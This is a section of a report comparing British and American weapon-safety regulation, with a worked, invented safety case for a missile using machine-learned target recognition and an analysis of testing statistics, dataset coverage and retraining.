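An independent review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in October 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had presented the task as finished while about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and about 30 per cent unclassified, and had not told the ministry how many remained.

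The review recommended shorter documents that the people operating the equipment could understand and would help write. It also proposed renaming them "risk cases", to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the equipment was safe. The ministry kept the old name, but it set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made individual senior officers, known as duty holders, personally responsible for safe operation. The Defence Safety Authority followed in 2015. The ministry describes it as an independent authority that regulates safety across defence and investigates accidents, though it operates under a charter from the defence secretary.

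The current standard addresses part of the criticism by requiring engineering work that can reveal counter-evidence. But the contractor still writes the case and has a commercial interest in finishing it. There is also a risk of assuming that long service shows a weapon like Phalanx is safe. Phalanx has spent decades at sea but has rarely fired at a real missile, so most of those years provide little evidence about what it would do in combat near friendly aircraft.

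### What the United States requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a general method for hazard analysis. Engineers identify what could go wrong, rate its severity and likelihood, reduce the risk and record what remains. An official must then accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The Pentagon considers this acceptance essential. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a working group identified 31 outside standards that might replace MIL-STD-882E. Only one seemed viable, and the group rejected it partly because it did not require risk acceptance before exposure.

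MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012 but is apparently still current. The latest version listed in a catalogue is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the 2012 text with one change. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F, if the Pentagon's standards council approved. A U.S. Air Force (2026) safety instruction dated 1 May still cites 882E.

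The 2023 change added provisions on civilian harm. The Pentagon's action plan had called for safety reviews to incorporate features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, but the wording that Hales reproduces is weaker. It defines civilian harm and adds measures against it to the examples of requirements that engineers must identify if they apply. An American missile could therefore still pass its hazard review without an abort command if nobody had identified one as a requirement.

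MIL-STD-882E also rates software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment, using five categories that Smith lists in a conference presentation. The examples below are one reading of the category definitions and not official ratings. The last column applies if an error could kill someone.

| Control category | What the software does | Possible example | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
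| 1. Autonomous | Controls the equipment with no assured chance for anyone or anything to intervene | Phalanx in automatic mode, in a target's last 2 kilometres | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard | Phalanx in automatic mode, against a slow and distant aircraft | The same |
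| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands or critical information, with several independent safeguards | Phalanx's "recommend fire" message, if the crew has other evidence | The same, without the analysis of code |
| 4. Influential | Gives information that people use in decisions, though they need not act on it to prevent an accident | A display of friendly flight times | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety tests |
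| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and gives no safety information | A program for ordering food | None |

These names are easy to confuse with the weapon classes in Directive 3000.09. The directive classifies a weapon mainly by who selects the target, whereas MIL-STD-882E classifies software by whether anything can intervene in time. The directive exempts Phalanx's automatic mode from senior review, but under MIL-STD-882E the same mode could require the most demanding software checks, because nobody can veto its fastest shots. Those checks include analysing the code, which reveals little if the software was trained on data.

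### The Navy's review board

The US Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board examines weapons and combat systems throughout their development. The board is independent of the programme it reviews, but it is part of the Navy. According to a chart by the Naval Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, its members come from the fleet, the Marine Corps, the Navy's safety and health centres, and the commands that buy ships and aircraft.

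The WSESRB gives advice but does not accept risks itself. *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, a web page by the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center, which is a member of the board, refers to recommendations to the relevant commander or programme executive. The officials responsible for buying the weapon then decide.

The services' boards jointly review weapons intended for two or more parts of the Pentagon, under a process set out in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014). Their main tool is a "safety data package", and the department's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* explains how to prepare one. The Navy and the Air Force both use LRASM, so a package for it probably exists. Weapons bought to meet urgent needs also require an analysis, and a U.S. Air Force memorandum created a process for them.

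### One hazard in both systems

The hazard is that the launcher in the frigate example, while in automatic mode, fires at a friendly aircraft.

An American analyst would rate the severity as catastrophic, the worst of four categories, because people could die. The likelihood is harder to rate. In an invented example, friendly aircraft pass the ship 100 times during the launcher's service life while it is in automatic mode. On each pass, the software has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking the aircraft for a missile, IFF has a 1 in 100 chance of missing the friendly reply, and the officer has a 1 in 10 chance of failing to stop the shot. If these failures are independent, the chance of a mistaken shot is one in a million per pass, or about 0.01 per cent over the launcher's life.

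| Assumption | Chance over 100 passes | Likelihood | Risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards work as above | 0.01% | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| A faulty receiver misses half of all friendly replies | 0.5% | Occasional | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| No evidence supports the figure for the software | 9.5% | Probable | High | The service's top acquisition official |

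The last row follows a cautious rule in a Pentagon handbook that Smith quotes. Analysts must set the probability of a software error to one unless someone has given grounds for a lower figure. A probability of one is accurate for the friendly jet that returns low and fast, because software working exactly as designed will treat it as a target.

The programme manager could accept the risk alone only if the lifetime chance fell below one in a million. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree before the official signs. The top official may accept a risk even if it is high, so the signature shows only that somebody senior took responsibility for it.

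In Britain, the contractor would enter the same hazard in its log and consider ways to reduce it in a fixed order of preference. The first option would be to remove the automatic mode, but that would leave the ship exposed to fast missiles. The contractor would then consider engineering controls, such as a better IFF check, before procedures, such as switching to manual when friendly aircraft are due. The standard has no single risk table for every weapon, so the project uses the scale that its part of defence requires.

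| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety case, supported by a hazard log | Hazard analysis, supported by a tracking system |
| Result in the first row above | The project's own risk rating, and a judgement on whether the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable | "Serious" |
| Outside check | Safety auditor and munitions panel | Weapon safety review board |
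| Signature | Accountable person | Programme executive officer |

A broken receiver should prompt a reassessment of the risk in both systems. In Britain it would be counter-evidence, and the contractor would have to review the safety case. In the United States it would raise the risk rating from serious to high. On USS Gettysburg, the crew on watch did not know about the IFF faults. Even a good original analysis could not protect anyone unless the people maintaining that analysis received reports from the ship.

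### A gap in the rules for buying software

The Pentagon's rules for buying software also apply to new targeting programs. Lugo and Davis tested those rules in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), using a hypothetical program that combines images, radar data and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a person. They followed the program through the planning phase and compared it with ordinary flight-planning software. They judged whether the guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for each of five concerns.

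They found explicit support for testing and partial support for data, cybersecurity and traceability, later updates, and human oversight. The core guidance requires no document dedicated to human oversight. The Pentagon's AI principles cover the subject, but there is no fixed step at which a programme must prove, before development starts, that a person will be able to override the system or switch it off. This gap matters little for the flight-planning software, because a planner can check the route against known fuel and weather data.

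The evidence is limited because one of the two researchers made all the judgements, the program was imaginary, and a real project office might write an oversight plan without being told to. The researchers' list of governing documents also leaves out Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882E. The finding therefore applies to one route for buying software and does not show that American weapons lack rules on human control. The gap matters most for programs that only recommend or label targets, because the directive covers those least clearly.

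### What the public can read

The standards, the Pentagon's guide to safety data packages and the first part of JSP 936 are public, but only other kinds of evidence are available for the systems themselves.

| System | Main public evidence | An important omission |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM | Yearly summaries by the Pentagon's test office | How many other ships were near the target |
| Harpy and Harop | The manufacturer's brochures | The number of launches and mistakes |
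| Brimstone | Data sheets and press accounts | How often the radar picks the wrong vehicle |
| Phalanx | A training manual and accounts of accidents | Why the gun fired at Missouri's chaff |
| SeaRAM | A summary of a classified test report | Trials with friendly aircraft nearby |
| Patriot | Summaries of inquiries and an engineer's account | The error rate after the changes |
| Aegis on USS Gettysburg | A heavily redacted investigation | Test results for the corrected software |
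| F-35 sensor fusion | A paper by four of its engineers | Whether its confidence percentages are accurate |
| Project Overwatch | A company announcement | The model's accuracy |

None of these documents is a safety case, a summary of one, a hazard log, a safety data package or an audit of such a document. Either government may have released one in response to a freedom-of-information request without it becoming widely known, so the table cannot show that either has refused to do so.

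### Secrecy and independent review

Governments have a good reason to keep the full documents secret. A hazard log lists the ways a weapon can fail, and an enemy could use an entry describing when IFF misses replies. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs, and engineers may write more frankly if they do not expect publication. Freedom-of-information law in both countries allows officials to withhold material on such grounds.

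These reasons apply much less to an outside expert with a security clearance. Such a reviewer could challenge assumptions that a contractor and its customer share, as those responsible for the Nimrod did. Before 2003, an outsider might have asked why Patriot's software counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. But cleared reviewers can also be wrong, and the public would have to trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence.

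Safety cases could partly follow the example of the Pentagon's test office, which publishes short summaries of classified reports, including unfavourable ones. A summary of a safety case could give its date, the software version it covers, who reviewed it, how many hazards remain open and the seniority of the official who accepted them. A low number of open hazards could result from a careless search as easily as from a safe weapon, so readers would also need the reviewer's opinion of the search. Publishing the share of Nimrod hazards still open would have given an enemy little help, but it could have prompted the ministry to demand the missing work before the aircraft was lost.

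## A worked safety argument for learned target recognition

No safety case for a weapon with learned target recognition appears to be public, so this section uses an invented one to illustrate what such a document would have to show. The missile, its limits and its test results are fictional, but the methods for building the argument and the experiments on target recognition are real.

### Methods from York and the Pentagon

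The University of York has published voluntary guidance on two methods for writing safety cases. SACE is for a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS is for a component that uses machine learning.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides safety assurance into eight stages. Engineers first define where and how the system may operate. They look for dangerous scenarios, describe how the system should behave to stay safe in them, and turn that description into requirements. They then justify the design and look for new failures it could cause. The seventh stage covers what the system does outside its permitted conditions, and the eighth is verification, which means gathering evidence that the system meets its requirements.

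*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of AMLAS. Engineers identify the safety requirements that apply to the learned component and translate them into measurable targets. They justify the training data, then the choice and training of the model. The model must then pass tests on data its developers never used, and pass again after engineers install it in the system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector, reports that this process produces 34 pieces of evidence. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* also lists cases for a wildfire alarm and a program that recommends sepsis treatment, but none for a weapon.

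SACE covers only the work before a system enters service, but the framework that Kapusta and colleagues proposed for American defence systems also covers the period of use. A programme first describes the system, defines the claims it has to support and agrees on what will count as evidence. Engineers then test the system and fix problems until reviewers accept the case. As long as the system is in use, they monitor it, control every change, investigate incidents and reassess the case.

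All three methods leave others to set the acceptable level of risk. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest deriving that level from the performance of an existing system, from safety standards or from the views of experts and users. A navy could demand that a new missile make no more mistakes than the old one, but the navy would need to know how many the old one makes.

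### The invented missile and its main claim

The missile flies at 270 metres a second and carries an infrared camera. Before launch, a commander assigns it one enemy frigate. A trained program classifies each vessel in view as "match", "no match" or "uncertain". Once the search begins, the missile has no dependable radio link, so nobody can correct a wrong classification.

| Condition | What the safety case permits |
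|---|---|
| Target | A frigate of one of two enemy classes |
| Area | Open sea at least 50 kilometres from any coast, with no more than five other vessels in the search area |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 10 kilometres, no heavy rain, and waves below 2.5 metres |
| Information | A position report no more than 15 minutes old when the search begins, because the area to search grows as the report ages |

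The safety case has to support this claim:

> Under the permitted conditions and throughout its service life, the missile will attack the wrong type of vessel in fewer than 1 in 200 launches and hit its assigned frigate in at least 80 per cent of launches.

This claim covers both risk and effectiveness, as does the general claim that Kapusta and colleagues propose. If it covered only risk, a missile that always broke off its attack would satisfy it.

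Engineers then have to work out how low the program's error rate must be for the claim to hold. If the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching each of five other vessels, the chance of at least one false match is at most 5 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 200, even if the errors are not independent. The program must therefore wrongly match fewer than 1 in 1,000 vessels.

Five supporting claims connect the evidence to the main claim.

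| Supporting claim | Invented evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the images represent the vessels and conditions the missile will meet | 60,000 infrared images of 40 types of vessel from six sea areas | Few show the enemy frigates at close range, and many of those are computer-generated |
| **Model:** the program wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 other vessels | An independent team's recordings of 3,000 passes by other vessels, with no false match | The recordings may not resemble wartime encounters |
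| **Integration:** the program works as well in the missile as in the laboratory | A rerun of the recordings on the missile's computer, and 20 live shots that all hit the assigned practice ship | Twenty shots are too few to reveal a rare failure |
| **Limits:** the missile breaks off outside the permitted conditions or when the program is uncertain | 500 simulated flights in which it did so every time | The program can be wrong without being uncertain |
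| **Human use:** commanders launch only under the permitted conditions | 30 exercises without an improper launch | Commanders in a war will have less time and poorer information |

The safety case should also include the objections. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls them "argument defeaters" and offers templates for recording them, which were discussed in workshops with UK Ministry of Defence staff.

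### Whether the images cover the sea

Under AMLAS, engineers justify four properties of their data. The images have to be relevant, meaning similar to what the missile's own camera will record, and their labels have to be accurate. The data also has to be balanced, with enough examples of each type of vessel, and complete, with examples of each type in every relevant condition.

Completeness is hard to achieve because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations. In a road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations (4³ × 3³). The same number for each of 40 vessel types would total 69,120, more than the missile's 60,000 images.

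Public images would not fill the gaps. In *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) write that public collections of paired infrared and visible images come mostly from cities and do not capture how fog and reflections degrade images at sea. In *Domain Adaptation from Generated Multi-Weather Images for Unsupervised Maritime Object Classification*, Song, Huo and colleagues (2025) used AI-generated images to compensate for a shortage of images of rare ships and weather, and their classifier became more accurate. But a generated image of an enemy frigate contains only what its makers know about the ship, so generating more will not supply details they missed.

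### How many trials the claim needs

Suppose the program's true failure rate is p. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Estimate from 3/n | Exact upper bound |
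|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Even if all 20 live shots succeed, the weapon could therefore still make a wrong attack in nearly one launch in seven. One failure in the 20 would raise the bound to 21.6 per cent. The engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, or about 4,740 if one trial fails.

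The same 20 shots are much better evidence for the other half of the main claim, which requires a hit rate of at least 80 per cent. If the failure rate is at most 13.9 per cent, the hit rate is at least 86.1 per cent. A small number of trials can show that a missile usually works, but not that it rarely makes a particular mistake.

The 3,000 recordings are enough only if they are independent. Suppose they show 300 vessels, each passing ten times. If the program always gives the same answer for the same vessel, the engineers have only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1 per cent. With five vessels in the search area, the risk of a wrong attack could then be as high as 5 per cent per launch, ten times the limit.

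The trials must also be representative. Suppose the recordings cover the conditions of only 98 per cent of wartime encounters. The engineers have no evidence about the other 2 per cent, so a cautious reviewer has to allow for failure in all of them. The overall bound is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.1 per cent. A million more recordings from the same conditions could not bring it below 2 per cent.

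### What recordings and simulation can add

An aircraft can carry the camera past thousands of ships and record them without using up a missile. Engineers can replay the recordings for every new version of the program and compare the results directly. But in flight the program's output affects where the missile turns and what its camera records next, which a fixed recording can't reproduce.

Simulation can reproduce this interaction and create rare or dangerous scenes, such as a passenger ferry crossing in front of the frigate. SACE recommends testing over a wide range of scenarios, but *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) points out that SACE gives little guidance on how to do so.

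As with LRASM, simulated results count as evidence only if the simulation is accurate. Even if it correctly predicted the result of all 20 live shots, by the same formula it could still be wrong about 13.9 per cent of shots. Comparing the simulation with the live shots at each stage of the flight, including the images, the program's answers and the missile's course, would reveal more, because each shot then provides many measurements. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but trials with the physical arm revealed gaps.

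Live shots are still needed to find faults that arise only in the complete missile. For example, the missile's computer might need a compressed version of the model, and compression can make a model less accurate. Paterson and colleagues therefore want engineers to rerun the verification tests on the hardware that will run the model.

### How recognition fails when the scene changes

A model can score very well on new images from familiar places and fail almost completely elsewhere. Shaya (2026) demonstrated this in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* with radar images from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained a network on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it in factory, urban and woodland scenes.

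| What the network could see | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Random guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time. The network could often correctly identify a vehicle that Shaya had removed from the picture, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. These associations caused errors in new scenes, so hiding the background improved the results. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, recognising 16.8 per cent of the vehicles in new scenes.

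Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle. It averaged 57 per cent when that angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45.

Shaya also tested an incomplete library, in which 30 types had training images from the test angle and ten did not. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised only 9.0 per cent of the pictures of those ten types and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the other 30. It had to pick one of the 40 types, so the experiment shows which wrong answers to expect from an incomplete library, but not how well a rule for answering "unknown" would have worked.

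These were radar images of land vehicles, so the percentages do not carry over to an infrared camera at sea. The little evidence available for ships shows a similar pattern. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) tested one detector on four collections of infrared images, and its score ranged from 0.608 to 0.001 on a scale where 1 means a perfect outline of the target. Performance dropped sharply on a collection of tiny ships seen from space, a much harder view than the missile's. The review *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that ripples, clouds and wakes easily cause false and missed detections at sea.

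The missile's engineers could check for the same weakness by keeping one of the six sea areas out of training and testing the program there. They could also hide the ships in the pictures and see whether the program still recognises them. Shaya recommends publishing the result of this check beside any accuracy figure. If the 3,000 recordings come from the same waters as the training images, testing on them cannot rule out the weakness.

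Deliberate deception weakens the statistical argument further. The formula treats wartime encounters as random draws from the same conditions as the trials, but an opponent will try to create conditions in which the program fails. Kapusta and colleagues call for separate tests by people who try to mislead the system. Passing those tests shows only that the program withstood the deceptions the testers tried.

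### Breaking off when uncertain

The missile has to detect when it is outside its limits. SACE warns that a system often has to rely on an indirect measurement, such as the reading from a car's rain sensor. The missile might estimate visibility from the contrast in its images. Since that estimate can be wrong, the engineers should make the missile break off well before visibility falls to 10 kilometres.

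Mathematical proof can help set such a limit. Paterson and colleagues describe a way to prove that fog below a certain density will not change a model's answer for any image in a test set. The proof depends on a mathematical model of fog and covers only those images. These methods also can't yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

SACE also requires a plan for minimising risk when the system is outside its permitted conditions. A car might pull over or hand control to its driver, but Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. The missile would cover about 9.5 kilometres in that time, and its link may not work. Under the safety case, the missile therefore dives into a patch of empty sea that the planners chose beforehand.

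An "uncertain" answer can trigger the same dive, but a weapon whose program gives that answer too often will rarely hit a target. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) tested software that identifies types of ship by their underwater sound and rejects unknown types. The software wrongly rejected 30.0 per cent of clips of known types if the vessel had appeared in training, and 45.1 per cent if it had not. Its score for separating known types from unknown ones fell from 71.0 to 54.3 for vessels absent from training, where 50 is no better than guessing.

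If the missile's program refused 45.1 per cent of frigates it had never seen, the missile could hit at most 54.9 per cent of them, well short of the required 80 per cent. Engineers could make the program refuse less often, but it would then accept more false matches. Refusal also doesn't prevent mistakes that the program makes with high confidence.

A separate safeguard that does not use the learned program could catch some of those mistakes. It could stop the missile from attacking anything outside the permitted area, for instance, whatever the program's answer. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where six British public and industry bodies discussed what they expect from civilian inspection robots, including evidence that the AI and the safety system are independent.

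### What the commander has to know

The limit of five other vessels works only if somebody counts them correctly. Suppose a patrol aircraft reports five but misses 15 small fishing boats. The program may still meet its requirement of wrongly matching fewer than 1 in 1,000 vessels, but the risk of a wrong attack could reach 20 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 50, and the main claim would fail.

The 30 exercises are weak evidence that commanders will respect the limits. Even if the exercises were independent and realistic, the rate of improper launches could be as high as 9.5 per cent. In a war, a commander may also be tempted to launch into crowded waters, relying on "uncertain" as a safeguard.

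The evidence that Abeywickrama and colleagues would expect includes a guarantee that operators can intervene when necessary. No such guarantee is possible once the missile begins its search, so the safety case has to rely on the decision to launch. It should include a plain statement of this for the commander, along with the date of the position report and the number of unidentified vessels.

### What retraining reopens

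Kapusta and colleagues treat retraining as a change that programmes must manage, and Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage of AMLAS to every update. How much of the safety argument engineers have to redo depends on what they changed.

| Claim | After training on more images of the same ships | After adding a third enemy class |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Justify the new images and labels | Show that the new class has enough images in every condition |
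| Model | Repeat the full test on fresh recordings | Do the same, and add vessels that resemble the new class |
| Integration | Rerun the tests on the missile's computer | Do the same |
| Limits | Check again when the program answers "uncertain" | Do the same, and justify the wider choice of targets |
| Human use | Tell commanders what has changed | Train commanders again |

The old live firings are still evidence that the engine, steering and other unchanged parts work, but they provide little evidence about how the new version of the recognition software will classify targets.

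Each new version needs fresh recordings because developers may have used the failures in an earlier test to improve it, giving it an unfair advantage on that test. Even with fresh recordings, frequent retraining makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. A version that wrongly matches exactly 1 in 1,000 vessels does not meet the requirement, but it has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If engineers test 20 such versions, each on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The F-35 program that learned a new type of radar within minutes of retraining shows how quickly versions could multiply. A safety case should therefore record every version tested, including those that failed.

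Logs from ships and aircraft can reveal errors that the tests missed. Each entry should contain the image, the program's classification, the software version and the vessel's true identity, if someone later establishes it. A missile that hits its target destroys its own log unless it transmits the data first, so most entries will come from practice flights and broken-off attacks.

Incident reports can also reveal hazards that nobody listed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, it sometimes classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the affected tissue. Its designers had not identified this hazard, so the team had to revise its hazard analysis. For the missile, a report of a false match that the area rule stopped might be equally useful. The number of reports is not an error rate, because other false matches may go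 unnoticed.

### Claims the evidence does not support

An official who read this invented safety case would have no sound basis for claiming any of the following:

- **The program wrongly matches fewer than 1 in 1,000 vessels in war.** The recordings support this figure only if they are independent and cover wartime conditions almost completely.
- **The missile hits real enemy frigates at least 80 per cent of the time.** All 20 live shots were at practice ships, and the program may refuse more often when it meets a frigate it has never seen.
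- **The missile can tell its assigned frigate from a sister ship.** The program recognises a class, and no test put two ships of the same class in the search area.
- **The missile breaks off whenever it leaves the permitted conditions.** The 500 simulated flights cover only departures that the engineers thought of.
- **The missile withstands deliberate deception.** The evidence includes no tests by people trying to mislead it.
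- **The next version is at least as safe.** The evidence belongs to the version that the engineers tested.
- **A wrong attack in 1 in 200 launches is acceptable.** Trials can estimate the risk, but they cannot settle whether anyone should accept it.
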